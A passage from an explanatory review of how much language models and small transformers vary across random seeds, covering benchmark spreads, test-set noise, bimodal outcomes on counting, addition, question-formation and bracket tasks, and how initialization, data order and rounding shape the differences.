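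Scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on BoolQ. On other tests of this type, they varied by 1 to 3 points. Scores varied more on tests in which the model had to write out an answer. They varied by up to 9 points on FDA and 8 points on SWDE, which both test whether a model can retrieve facts from a document it has just read, and by 3 to 5 points on the others. Changing the seed normally altered both the initialization and the data, but scores still varied widely when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the initialization.

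These numbers are much larger than those of Madaan and colleagues partly because Allen-Zhu gives the full range from lowest to highest score, while Madaan and colleagues give standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the range of eight runs is on average about 2.8 standard deviations, so a range of 4 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a range of 9 points to about 3.2. This conversion narrows the gap between the studies but does not close it. Allen-Zhu's models were also smaller and had less than half as much training text, and the two sets of benchmarks only partly overlap. HellaSwag was among the steadier tests in both studies.

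Among the studies that repeated pretraining, Allen-Zhu's comes closest to a comparison at equal loss. Retrieval scores varied by 8 or 9 points across the eight runs, even though perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable. A 2-point gain from a new architecture could therefore easily be luck if each design was run only once.

Some abilities showed no useful variation because the models lacked them. In one of Allen-Zhu's tests, the model is given three people's birth years, along with the fact that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. It then has to say when one of those other people was born. No architecture did much better than guessing, so a small spread between runs on such a test means only that they all failed.

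### Three runs at 3 billion parameters

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tests whether a model learns better if it first trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets. Most of its results come from single runs. To check that the seed was not responsible for the results, the researchers trained their main 3-billion-parameter configuration three times on 21 billion tokens, both with and without this warm-up. The seed changed the initialization and the data order.

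The table gives results for the three runs without the warm-up. Each score is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training, which smooths out some of the noise.

| Test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over general tasks | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 69.8 | 69.7 | 70.0 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 47.4 | 47.0 | 47.7 | 0.7 |
| LAMBADA | 48.5 | 48.1 | 49.4 | 1.3 |
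| Social IQa (social common sense) | 42.9 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 1.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 32.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 2.0 |
| BLiMP (grammar), overall | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 1.6 |
| BLiMP, binding | 82.2 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 0.1 |
| BLiMP, quantifiers | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 6.9 |
| BLiMP, negative polarity | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 8.0 |

The general average is steady partly because gains and losses offset each other. Run 1 was the best of the three on Social IQa and the worst on OpenBookQA. BLiMP tests whether a model gives the higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs that differ in one grammatical feature. The overall BLiMP score is also an average over very different results. The runs scored almost identically on binding, which concerns words such as "himself", but differed by 8 points on negative polarity, which concerns words such as "any" and "ever" that need a suitable context.

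Those 8 points can't be assumed to be a permanent difference between the runs, because scores on quantifiers and negative polarity also varied sharply from one checkpoint to the next within a single run, far more than scores on other kinds of grammar. In a longer run, with the warm-up and a different training text, the overall BLiMP score fell from 79.5% to 64.4% between 84 billion and 100 billion tokens, while the general average rose from 56.8 to 59.1. A model's grammar score can therefore depend heavily on when training stops, even while its average is improving.

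The repeated runs were still enough to support the paper's conclusion that the warm-up raises the general average, which rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with the three seeds. The effect on BLiMP was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested that the warm-up slightly hurt or slightly helped.

### How much of the spread is real

Some of the difference between two models' benchmark scores can come from chance in how they produce their answers. A model often draws each token of an answer at random according to its probabilities, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If a model has an even chance of solving 30 of the 164 HumanEval problems and always gets the same result on the rest, its score has a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.25)/164, or about 1.7 points, across attempts. This is as large as the spread between the ten final models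 of Madaan and colleagues. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging over many attempts, or avoid it by always taking the most probable token.

Sampling error is easier to calculate. If a model has a true accuracy of p, its score on n randomly chosen questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This measures how much the score would vary with a new set of questions, not how much a second run would differ on the same ones. A test that happens to contain many easy questions raises the scores of both runs, which is why the HellaSwag spread can be less than half of the sampling error.

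A short test can also make equally good models look unequal. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2024) argues that this effect accounts for most of the variation between ordinary training runs. The main evidence comes from image recognition, where training takes little enough compute to repeat many thousands of times. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories with 10,000 test images. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

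Jordan then split the test images into two halves. If some seeds really produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other, but they hardly did. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

This happens because a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognized one difficult image and 60.7% recognized another. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% would recognize both, and 21.83% did. A network that recognizes one of these images is therefore no more likely to recognize the other. The total score varies much as the number of heads varies in a series of coin tosses.

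Jordan uses this to estimate how much the runs would vary on an unlimited supply of test images:

true variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

Here n is the number of test examples and εᵢ is the share of runs that get example i wrong. The sum gives the variance that independent errors would produce, and only the remaining variance reflects real differences in accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 networks, subtracting the sum lowers the standard deviation from 0.149 points to 0.033, so choosing the seed with the best test score would barely improve accuracy on new images.

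In this sense, most in-distribution variation is harmless, but only for average accuracy. The networks still disagree about individual images, so a person who cares about one image can get a different result depending on the seed.

Jordan also shows that the argument fails when training is too short or unstable. After four passes through the CIFAR-10 data instead of 64, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the real one was 0.52. To test unstable training, Jordan fine-tuned both versions of BERT 1,000 times on a small paraphrase task. The correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21 for the base version, but only from 2.24 to 2.08 for the large version. Dodge and colleagues used the large version, so at least some of the good seeds they found were probably better than average on new examples too.

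The most important exception occurs when the test examples differ in kind from the training examples. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and tested them on images from the same kind of source and on three sets that differed from the training images. The corrected variance was at least six times as large on each of those three sets as on the images from the same kind of source. The HANS results fit this pattern.

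Language model benchmarks do not clearly fall on either side of this line, because they are not random samples of the pretraining text and developers rarely train a model until it stops improving. Applying Jordan's formula properly would require every run's answer to every question, but Madaan and colleagues' table of results allows a rough check. Independent errors cannot produce a spread larger than the ordinary sampling error, so a larger observed spread would mean that some of the variation is real, subject to the uncertainty of having only ten runs.

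The spreads on HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and COPA are all below that limit, so they could come entirely from independent errors. On HumanEval, two runs that differed at random on only about 16 of the 164 problems would produce the spread of 1.75 points at the last checkpoint. On BIG-Bench Hard, the spread was 0.87 points against a sampling error of 0.55, which implies a real standard deviation of at least about 0.7 points. The spread on MMLU with letters also exceeds the limit, but the models were close to guessing there. Different runs may have favoured different letters, which would be a real difference in behaviour but not in knowledge.

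## Hundreds of small models that split into two groups

Ten or 25 runs are enough to roughly estimate the run-to-run spread, but too few to show the shape of the distribution. If one run in ten produces a model with some ability, a set of ten runs has a 35% chance of containing no such model. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Some researchers therefore train very small models on simple tasks, for which doing hundreds of runs is practical.

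Zhao and colleagues did this to study emergence, the apparently sudden appearance of an ability at a certain model size. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but scores on some tasks stay near zero for small models and then jump. Zhao and colleagues propose that the probability of acquiring the ability rises gradually with size, and that a jump appears because researchers usually train only one model of each size. Other explanations are that a model can acquire the ability only once it reaches a certain size, or that the jump comes from harsh scoring, such as giving no credit for a nearly correct answer. The paper first appeared as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), and the 2026 version adds an experiment on English grammar.

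### Counting and adding beyond the training length

Two of the tasks test length generalization, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. In the counting task, the prompt gives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and the model has to write every whole number from the first to the second. Zhao and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, with 250 seeds at each model size.

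The addition experiments used 200 seeds per model size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. Each model writes its answer backwards, starting with the units, so it can carry digits in the usual way. Each digit has a label marking its position, so the sum 34 + 28 = 62 becomes "a0 3 a1 4 + a0 2 a1 8 > a1 2 a0 6". An answer counts as correct only if every part is right.

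They enlarged the models either by adding layers or by adding attention heads to each layer. An attention head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step.

The smallest addition models all failed at 40 digits. Highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers, or two heads per layer. At many of the larger sizes, the runs' scores clustered near the top and bottom of the range, and the share near the top grew with model size. The counting runs formed similar clusters. Models with a single layer counted almost perfectly up to the trained length, but all of them failed at length 60, however wide they were.

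### A smooth probability behind a sudden jump

When runs fall into two clusters, the average score depends on three quantities:

mean score = p × success mean + (1 − p) × failure mean

Here p is the share of runs that succeed, the success mean is the average score of those runs, and the failure mean is the average score of the rest. Zhao and colleagues counted an addition run as successful if it scored above 20%, and a counting run if it scored above 50%.

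The table shows an invented example with six model sizes. Successful runs always average 90% and failed runs 5%, so only p changes.

| Model size | p | Mean score | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 13.5% | about 5% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 30.5% | about 5% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 43.3% | about 5% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 51.8% | about 90% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 64.5% | about 90% |
| 6 | 0.90 | 81.5% | about 90% |

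The mean never rises by more than 17 points from one size to the next. If the two clusters are equally narrow, the most common result stays at 5% for three sizes and then jumps by 85 points, even though p only moves from 0.45 to 0.55. The standard deviation across runs is also large. If all the runs within a cluster had the same score, it would be √(p(1 − p)) × 85 points, or 42.5 points when p is one half.

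Zhao and colleagues found this pattern on addition tasks. The most common score jumped at one model size, while the share of successful runs and their average score rose gradually, except from two layers to three, where the first successes appeared.

To measure how fast the whole distribution changed, they compared the runs at each size with the runs at the largest size using the Wasserstein distance. With equal numbers of runs, one can calculate it by sorting both sets of scores, pairing them in order and taking the root-mean-square difference:

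W = √[(1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th ranked scores in the two sets, and n is the number of runs in each. The distance fell sharply at the size where the first successes appeared, which was smaller than the size where the most common score jumped. Zhao and colleagues interpret this drop as marking the minimum capacity the task requires. Their account therefore still includes a size threshold, but at a size where most runs fail. How abrupt the threshold is remains uncertain, because going from two layers to three adds 50% to the depth and there is no size in between.

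The formula also helps explain an odd result on the counting task. With the number of layers fixed at four, making the models wider first lowered the average accuracy and then raised it. The successful runs kept improving, so the dip came from a fall in p. If p fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while the mean accuracy of successful runs rose from 80% to 85%, and failed runs scored 5%, the overall mean would drop from 72.5% to 53%. Larger language models show similar U-shaped curves on some tasks. A changing success rate could be the cause there too, but only repeated runs of those models could confirm it.

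### Two rules for forming a question

The lower cluster means something different in the grammar experiment than in the addition experiment. Zhao and colleagues used McCoy, Frank and Linzen's question-formation task, whose training questions fit two rules. The correct, hierarchical rule is to move the main verb's auxiliary, and the simpler, linear rule is to move the first auxiliary. The rules give different answers on the test sentences, so a model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. A score of 0% is therefore a sign of consistent behaviour, whereas a failed addition run can't do the longer sums.

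They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, with 80 seeds for each configuration. With three layers, the scores formed one cluster around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. The six-layer models applied a rule more consistently, but the seed affected which rule they applied. An average over runs would largely miss this change, because the runs at 0% cancel much of the gain from the runs at 100%.

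The training data also affected which rule a model learned. Besides questions, the models were also trained to copy statements, some of which favoured the hierarchical rule. When such statements rose to 10% of the copying examples, the average score jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Some runs still scored 0%, while others scored between 80% and 100%. Even when all the copied statements favoured the hierarchical rule, some runs learned the linear one.

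### How the training data shifts the odds

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained six-layer transformers on the same task, using the same 50 seeds for each version of the data. They found that centre-embedded sentences favour the hierarchical rule. In these sentences, a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table", where the verb "are" belongs with "keys" although "cabinet" is closer. In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end, so a model can match each verb with its subject by looking at the words just before it.

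None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no copied statements or only right-branching ones, but the models strongly favoured it when the copied statements were all centre-embedded. Every model scored 100% on ordinary test questions. Models never produce questions in the copying task, so they must have applied what they learned about sentence structure from copying to forming questions.

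Small changes in the mixture had large effects. Adding 1% right-branching statements to the centre-embedded ones made the hierarchical rule much less likely. Models trained on 99% right-branching statements consistently followed the linear rule and scored 0%. Models trained only on right-branching statements followed neither rule and scored about 25%, the level of random guessing.

The variety of grammatical structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than five, the models applied the hierarchical rule to familiar structures and guessed on unfamiliar ones. With at least 50, they reliably learned the hierarchical rule. Between about five and 20, the results were inconsistent across seeds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their own centre-embedded statements may not have been varied enough, which may be why some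 of their runs learned the linear rule even when trained only on those statements.

### Runs that never settle

Many of Qin and colleagues' runs did not finish in either cluster. To find out why, they tested each model every 2,000 steps and measured how much its accuracy on the unfamiliar sentences moved:

TV = (1/T) × Σ |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|

Here aₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t, T is the number of checkpoints, and TV stands for total variation. A run that stays at 0% or 100% has a TV near zero, while a run that swings by 30 points between checkpoints has a TV of 0.3.

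Nearly all stable runs ended at 0% or 100%. Runs with intermediate scores were usually still switching between the two rules, so their final scores depended partly on when training stopped. Results were similar on a second task, in which models changed past-tense verbs to the present tense and could make each verb agree with either its true subject or the nearest noun. Qin and colleagues note that the two clusters are clear only among stable runs. A histogram of final scores can therefore mix lasting differences between runs with differences that a few thousand more training steps would change.

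On the original version of the question-formation data, every run's training loss levelled off at about the same point, and every run followed the linear rule at that point. Afterwards, some runs moved to the hierarchical rule and others kept fluctuating, while their training loss and their accuracy on ordinary questions remained stable. The loss curve did not show which runs would change.

### Counting brackets or matching them

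Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, released 270 small transformers trained on an even simpler choice. Each model reads a string of brackets and classifies it as valid or invalid. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols, the two possible rules are:

- **Counting:** the string is valid if o(n) = c(n).
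- **Nesting:** the string is valid if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

Each training string satisfies either both rules or neither. The test strings, such as "())(()", have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest properly, so they satisfy only the counting rule. A model's score is the share of these strings it rejects.

Each model had one, two or three layers, one of two widths, and one of three strengths of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, one for each pairing of five initializations with three data orders. All 270 models classified at least 99% of the ordinary strings correctly.

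A fuller analysis, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), reports the models' scores on the test strings. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, so they followed the counting rule perfectly, and 61 of these had one layer. Twenty-eight models, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90%, but only three followed the nesting rule perfectly. Eighteen formed a third cluster at about 55%. They accepted any test string that began with an opening bracket, a crude rule they did not use on ordinary strings. Only 53% of the models scored at most 20% or at least 80%, so "two groups" is a simplification for this population.

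Much of the variation comes from depth, width and weight decay rather than chance. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count, and every two-layer model with the strongest weight decay learned the nesting rule. Li and colleagues fitted a predictor to 150 of the models and tested it on the rest. Using only those three settings, it ranked a model that followed the nesting rule above one that didn't 95% of the time. A histogram of all 270 models therefore exaggerates the effect of the random seed.

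Within some recipes, though, changing only the seed for initialization or only the seed for data order could move the score by more than 90 points. The two seeds had similar effects overall, as Dodge and colleagues had also found when fine-tuning BERT.

Li and colleagues could also partly predict which rule a model followed before testing it on unusual strings, by examining its attention on ordinary ones, where the models' answers were all alike. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings, as the nesting rule requires. However, about a third of the models that rejected that many had no such head.

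### Qwen models retrained on MMLU

These models are tiny and learn from artificial data. To get closer to ordinary language models, Zhao and colleagues used the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available pretrained models. Pretraining them many times would have been too expensive, so they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, different for each seed, and then trained the whole model further on a mixture of English news and multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU. They used 80 seeds in the main comparison and 20 for each data mixture with the larger model.

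When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's MMLU scores fell into separate clusters, possibly because of the answer format. Zhao and colleagues note that MMLU requires both subject knowledge and the ability to answer in the expected form, and they link the sudden improvements to the second requirement. The Qwen models kept most of their pretrained weights, so many of the lower-scoring runs may have retained the knowledge without relearning how to give the answer. Madaan and colleagues' models had a similar difficulty with lettered answers.

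The retraining only approximates repeated pretraining, and it is unclear whether it understates or overstates how much independently pretrained models would differ. All the runs share nearly everything Qwen learned in pretraining, which should make them more alike. But replacing the output layer damages a working model, and some of the clusters may reflect how well each run recovered. Madaan and colleagues' ten fully pretrained models can't resolve this, because they scored too close to chance on lettered questions to show whether better-trained models would split.

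### Checking that the clusters are real

Exact scoring can create clusters by itself. If a model gets each digit right 90% of the time, independently, it will get a whole 40-digit answer right only 1.5% of the time. At 99% per digit the figure is 67%, and at 99.9% it is 96%. A modest, continuous spread in digit accuracy could produce one group of runs near 0% and another near 100%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with measures that change continuously. For addition and counting, they took the probability the model gave to each correct token, found the lowest one in each answer, and averaged these over the test examples:

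score = (1/|X|) × Σ minᵢ p(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the answers x in the test set X

They used the lowest probability because errors are rare, and an average over all tokens would hide the one mistake that spoils an answer. The addition runs still formed two distinct groups, but the counting runs did so less clearly. With two layers, for example, about a quarter of the runs failed, and on a related measure based on loss they formed a broad hump instead of a sharp peak.

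For MMLU, the continuous measure was the loss on the correct answers, which showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy. Two models that guess can have the same accuracy and very different losses. If the correct letters are evenly distributed, a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 nats. A model that always gives 97% to A and 1% to each other option is also right a quarter of the time, but its loss is 3.46 nats. The clusters visible only in the loss appeared mainly among weak models trained on a mixture with only 5% questions, and among the larger models. Those among the larger models may be due to chance, because smoothed plots of 20 runs can easily show several bumps.

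Zhao and colleagues also applied Hartigan's dip test to the question-formation results, since a visual impression of two peaks is not enough. The test takes the curve that gives, for every score, the share of runs at or below it, finds the single-peaked distribution whose curve comes closest, and measures the largest remaining gap, called the dip. The dip for question formation was statistically significant, meaning it was larger than chance would normally produce in a sample of that size from a single-peaked distribution, so the test rejected a single peak. The test does not establish that there are exactly two peaks, and it can't distinguish settled runs from swinging ones.

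Training loss is the most useful comparison for models that appear equally good. Over 80 seeds, the distribution of the Qwen models' training loss had one smooth, nearly symmetrical peak, while the distribution of their loss on MMLU was irregular and clustered. The two losses could still be related despite these different shapes, since the runs on one side of the training-loss peak could be the ones that did better on MMLU.

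### Sudden improvements with size

These experiments show that a jump in a curve with one model per size need not reflect a jump in what models of that size can usually learn. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this by following single seeds across the sizes of the counting model. One seed gave a curve with an abrupt jump, and another gave an almost straight line. The same seed number produces unrelated initial weights at different sizes, so each curve is a series of independent draws. These two curves were the most extreme of 250, so they show how much curves can vary by chance but not how often they vary that much.

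In the invented example, if researchers train one model at each of the six sizes in the table, the results will show a single clean jump from failure to success about 40% of the time. In 59% of cases, at least one model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. So a gradual rise in p often produces a sudden jump, but it should produce reversals even more often. When a published curve jumps once and stays high over many sizes, p probably rose quickly, and the older idea of a threshold explains much of what happened. If neighbouring models on the curve differ in size by a factor of ten, p could go from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between them.

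Repeated pretraining runs can also split into clusters on single abilities while their benchmark averages stay steady. Suppose a benchmark depends equally on 100 separate skills, and each run has an even chance of acquiring each one. The standard deviation across runs is 50 points on any one skill, but only 5 points on the average if the skills are independent. With 1,000 skills, it falls to 1.6 points. Real skills are unlikely to be independent, and a shared requirement such as the answer format can change scores on many questions together, as may have happened with MMLU.

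We still don't know how many ordinary abilities behave this way. Zhao and colleagues chose counting and addition partly because earlier work had found that results on them varied widely between seeds. The question and bracket tasks leave out the examples that would show which rule is right, as did the 2018 experiments on recurrent networks.

The Pythia runs offer some evidence from normal pretraining. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models acquired several simple skills more often and, on average, earlier. One skill was working out which of two people mentioned in a sentence receives something from the other. At about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), most seeds often lacked this skill. The probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, also rose abruptly. However, each test used a single prompt, and the measured time of acquisition varied between prompts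 for the same skill.

If runs acquire a skill at random times, p is the share of runs that have acquired it by the end of training. Some runs in a lower cluster may then only be late, and longer training would move them up. This can't be the whole explanation for question formation, where stable runs can settle on the linear rule.

*Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) reports a comparable split in a different kind of training. Six of eight runs learned to solve several classes of equation, while the other two mostly solved the easiest class and got stuck repeating short cycles of steps on new problems. A software error also crashed both of those runs, but they had already stalled by then.

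Some sudden changes during training depend less on the seed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that the same token will follow it again. In six training configurations with three seeds each, the standard deviation in the number of steps before these heads appeared was only about 2% to 16%. These results suggest that some abilities can appear abruptly but at a predictable time, though three seeds could easily miss a rare failure.

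## Experiments that trace where the differences come from

Most of the experiments described so far changed the initialization and the data order together, so they show that runs differ but not why. Researchers can look for the cause by varying one source of randomness at a time, or by altering something inside a model and checking whether the ability changes.

### Initialization and data order

On ordinary text, initialization and data order matter about equally, and varying either one alone produces nearly the full spread. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports this pattern both in the models' losses and in a test that pooled the predictions of several models. Pooling lowers the loss only if the models make different mistakes. Varying either source alone gave most of the benefit, and varying data order helped more.

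*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured disagreement between small models that predict text one character at a time. Runs that differed in both initialization and data order disagreed only about 4% more, on average, than runs that differed in initialization alone. Initialization and data order also had similar effects in the bracket models of Li and colleagues.

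The Pythia runs should allow a cleaner comparison in ordinary language models. Besides the fifty runs described earlier, the PolyPythias release includes extra versions of the 160-million-parameter model. The "data-seed" versions share an initialization but differ in data order, and the "weight-seed" versions were meant to share a data order but differ in initialization. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used both sets to estimate how far each training example moved a model towards its final weights. They found that literature was relatively more influential early in training, and science and technology later. This pattern hardly varied among the weight-seed models and varied somewhat more among the data-seed models, so they suggested that data order may have the larger effect.

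However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the weight-seed models, which were supposed to have different initializations, all share the initialization and data order of the original Pythia-160M. Their close agreement is therefore not evidence about the effect of initialization, and the comparison by Nishida and colleagues can't rank the two sources of difference.

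While studying subliminal learning, Tang and colleagues trained two replacement models with different initializations and the same data order. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from data that never mentions it. They fine-tuned a teacher to favour a particular animal, had it generate number sequences, and trained a student on them. The effect was strongest when teacher and student started as the same model, so its strength indirectly measures how closely two models are related.

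They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. The figure was 47% when the two models shared only an initialization, 16% when they shared only a data order, and 19% when they shared neither. By this measure, a common initialization makes two Pythia models much more alike than a common data order does. This result did not extend to OLMo models, another open family, where the figure was 37% when teacher and student shared only an initialization and 48% when they shared only a training corpus. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, even starting from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

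The training procedure also affects how much the initialization influences the trained network. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varied the scale of the initial weights in image classifiers. With plain gradient descent on small batches and a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the scale, although every version fitted the training images almost perfectly. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 points. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer. The seed could still matter in those models, because it determines the random values of the initial weights rather than their scale.

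### Two runs with the same seed

Two runs can use the same seed and still produce different models. Computers round the result of each operation, so a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, neighbouring numbers just above 256 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s together first, then adding 256, gives 258. Training programs normally use more precise formats for long sums, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

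A graphics processor splits each large sum among many parallel units and may combine their results in a different order each time. A change of hardware or software can also change the order. Two runs with the same seed can therefore compute slightly different adjustments at the first step. The weights then differ in their last digits, which makes the next adjustments differ too. If a relative difference of one part in ten million grew by 1% per step, it would be as large as the weights themselves after about 1,600 of the 143,000 steps in a Pythia run. Developers can make a run exactly repeatable on the same system by forcing a fixed order of operations, but this usually slows training.

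Even a small disturbance can produce most of the spread in the final loss, according to earlier work by Jordan and by Summers and Dinneen cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

Tang and colleagues found that the final weights of the faulty weight-seed models were about as far from those of the original Pythia-160M as the data-seed models' weights were, even though the faulty models shared the original's initialization and data order. Rounding may explain this, but so could differences in the software or the state of the optimizer.

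### Changes late in a run

Two checkpoints from one run can also give different answers. In the Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues, a model's answers at step 10,000 agreed with its final answers only about as much as the answers of two finished models with different seeds agree with each other. The answers settled over the remaining steps.

The representations also settled. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much they changed between consecutive checkpoints as an angle, from 0° for no change to 90° for the maximum. The angle fell after step 10,000 and ended at around 20°, roughly following the learning rate, which also declines over training. Nishida and colleagues found that late updates made less direct progress. For most of the first 70,000 steps in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, at most about 1% of training examples moved the weights away from their final values,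 compared with 8% to 10% near the end.

Tang and colleagues repeated their number experiment on checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter models. The transfer of preferences stayed weak for much of pretraining, then rose sharply at a time that varied between runs. The abilities to pass on and to acquire a preference also developed separately. At step 85,000, for example, Pythia-160M passed on preferences better than it acquired them. Two models compared at the same step can therefore differ in an ability only because one developed it earlier.

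### Runs that share their early training

Researchers can find out when differences arise by training one model part of the way, making copies, and training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this with their character-level models. They measured disagreement as the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of their pooled prediction, which is zero if the models always give the same probabilities. They then compared the copies with fully independent runs and fitted a power law to the result:

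share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Here b is the amount of text the copies trained on together and T is the total for the whole run. The table gives values calculated from this formula. The researchers branched their runs at 0.5%, 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5% of training, and the other two rows are predictions.

| Shared part of training | Disagreement lost | Disagreement left |
|---|---|---|
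| 0.5% | 8% | 92% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 83% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 66% |
| 50% | 63% | 37% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 82% | 18% |

Copies that share an initialization and the first 0.5% of training end up with 92% of the usual disagreement. Most of it must therefore arise later, from the order of the remaining data and any rounding differences. The formula can't hold all the way to the end of training, because at b = T the copies are a single model and should have no disagreement, but the formula gives a reduction of only 86%.

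The disagreement shrank further when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained only small adapters on top of a shared late checkpoint. These models disagreed two to four times less than copies branched from the same checkpoint with all their weights trained. Fine-tuning several adapters on one pretrained model is therefore a poor substitute for repeating the pretraining.

These figures measure average disagreement on ordinary web text. The pattern may be different for a narrow ability. The copies of BERT, for example, shared all their pretraining and still differed widely on HANS.

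### 278 models of a synthetic world

In November 2026, Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park published *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, the most detailed attempt to trace a difference in ability to its cause. They pretrained 278 transformers, each with six layers and fewer than two million parameters, changing only the initialization and the data order.

The training text describes 5,175 cities, each with a fixed position on a map. The text never states these positions. Cities appear only as codes in seven kinds of geometric statement, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two cities. To predict the numbers in these statements, a model has to learn how the cities lie relative to one another.

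Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task: stating the signed angle between the line from one city to a second and the line from a third to a fourth. They counted an answer within 10° as correct. Each fine-tuning question took all four cities from the same group, either the Americas or the rest of the world, while the test questions combined cities from both groups. The pretraining statements had mixed the groups freely, so each model had the information it needed to place all the cities on one map.

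Random guessing scores 0.06 on the mixed questions, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. Yang and Park set a stricter threshold of 0.205, because models pretrained without any statement linking the two groups sometimes reached 0.20.

The final pretraining losses of the 278 runs were within a 5% band, but their scores on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 runs passed the threshold. Of these, 47 scored below 0.30, 12 scored between 0.30 and 0.40, and three scored 0.40 or more. This distribution looks more like a long tail than the two clusters in the addition experiments. Each score is a run's highest at any point during fine-tuning, so all the scores are slightly inflated. Most of the weak runs had learned the task in its familiar form, and the median accuracy on new questions about a single group was 0.89.

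The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned each of 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten seeds. Differences between the pretrained models accounted for 74% of the variance in scores. In another set of seven models, chosen to include both strong and weak ones, the figure was 90%.

### Why the lowest losses did not identify the good runs

Runs with lower pretraining loss tended to generalize better, but the correlation was only −0.41. Loss therefore accounts for about 17% (0.41²) of the variance in scores.

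Fifteen of the 278 runs (5.4%) scored at least 0.30. A random selection of 27 runs would contain one or two of these on average, and the 27 runs with the lowest losses contained two. The correlation comes from all 278 runs, most of them poor, and such a weak correlation is little help in finding the few exceptional ones. Still, two successes in 27 are too few to prove that the loss is useless for selection, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 24%.

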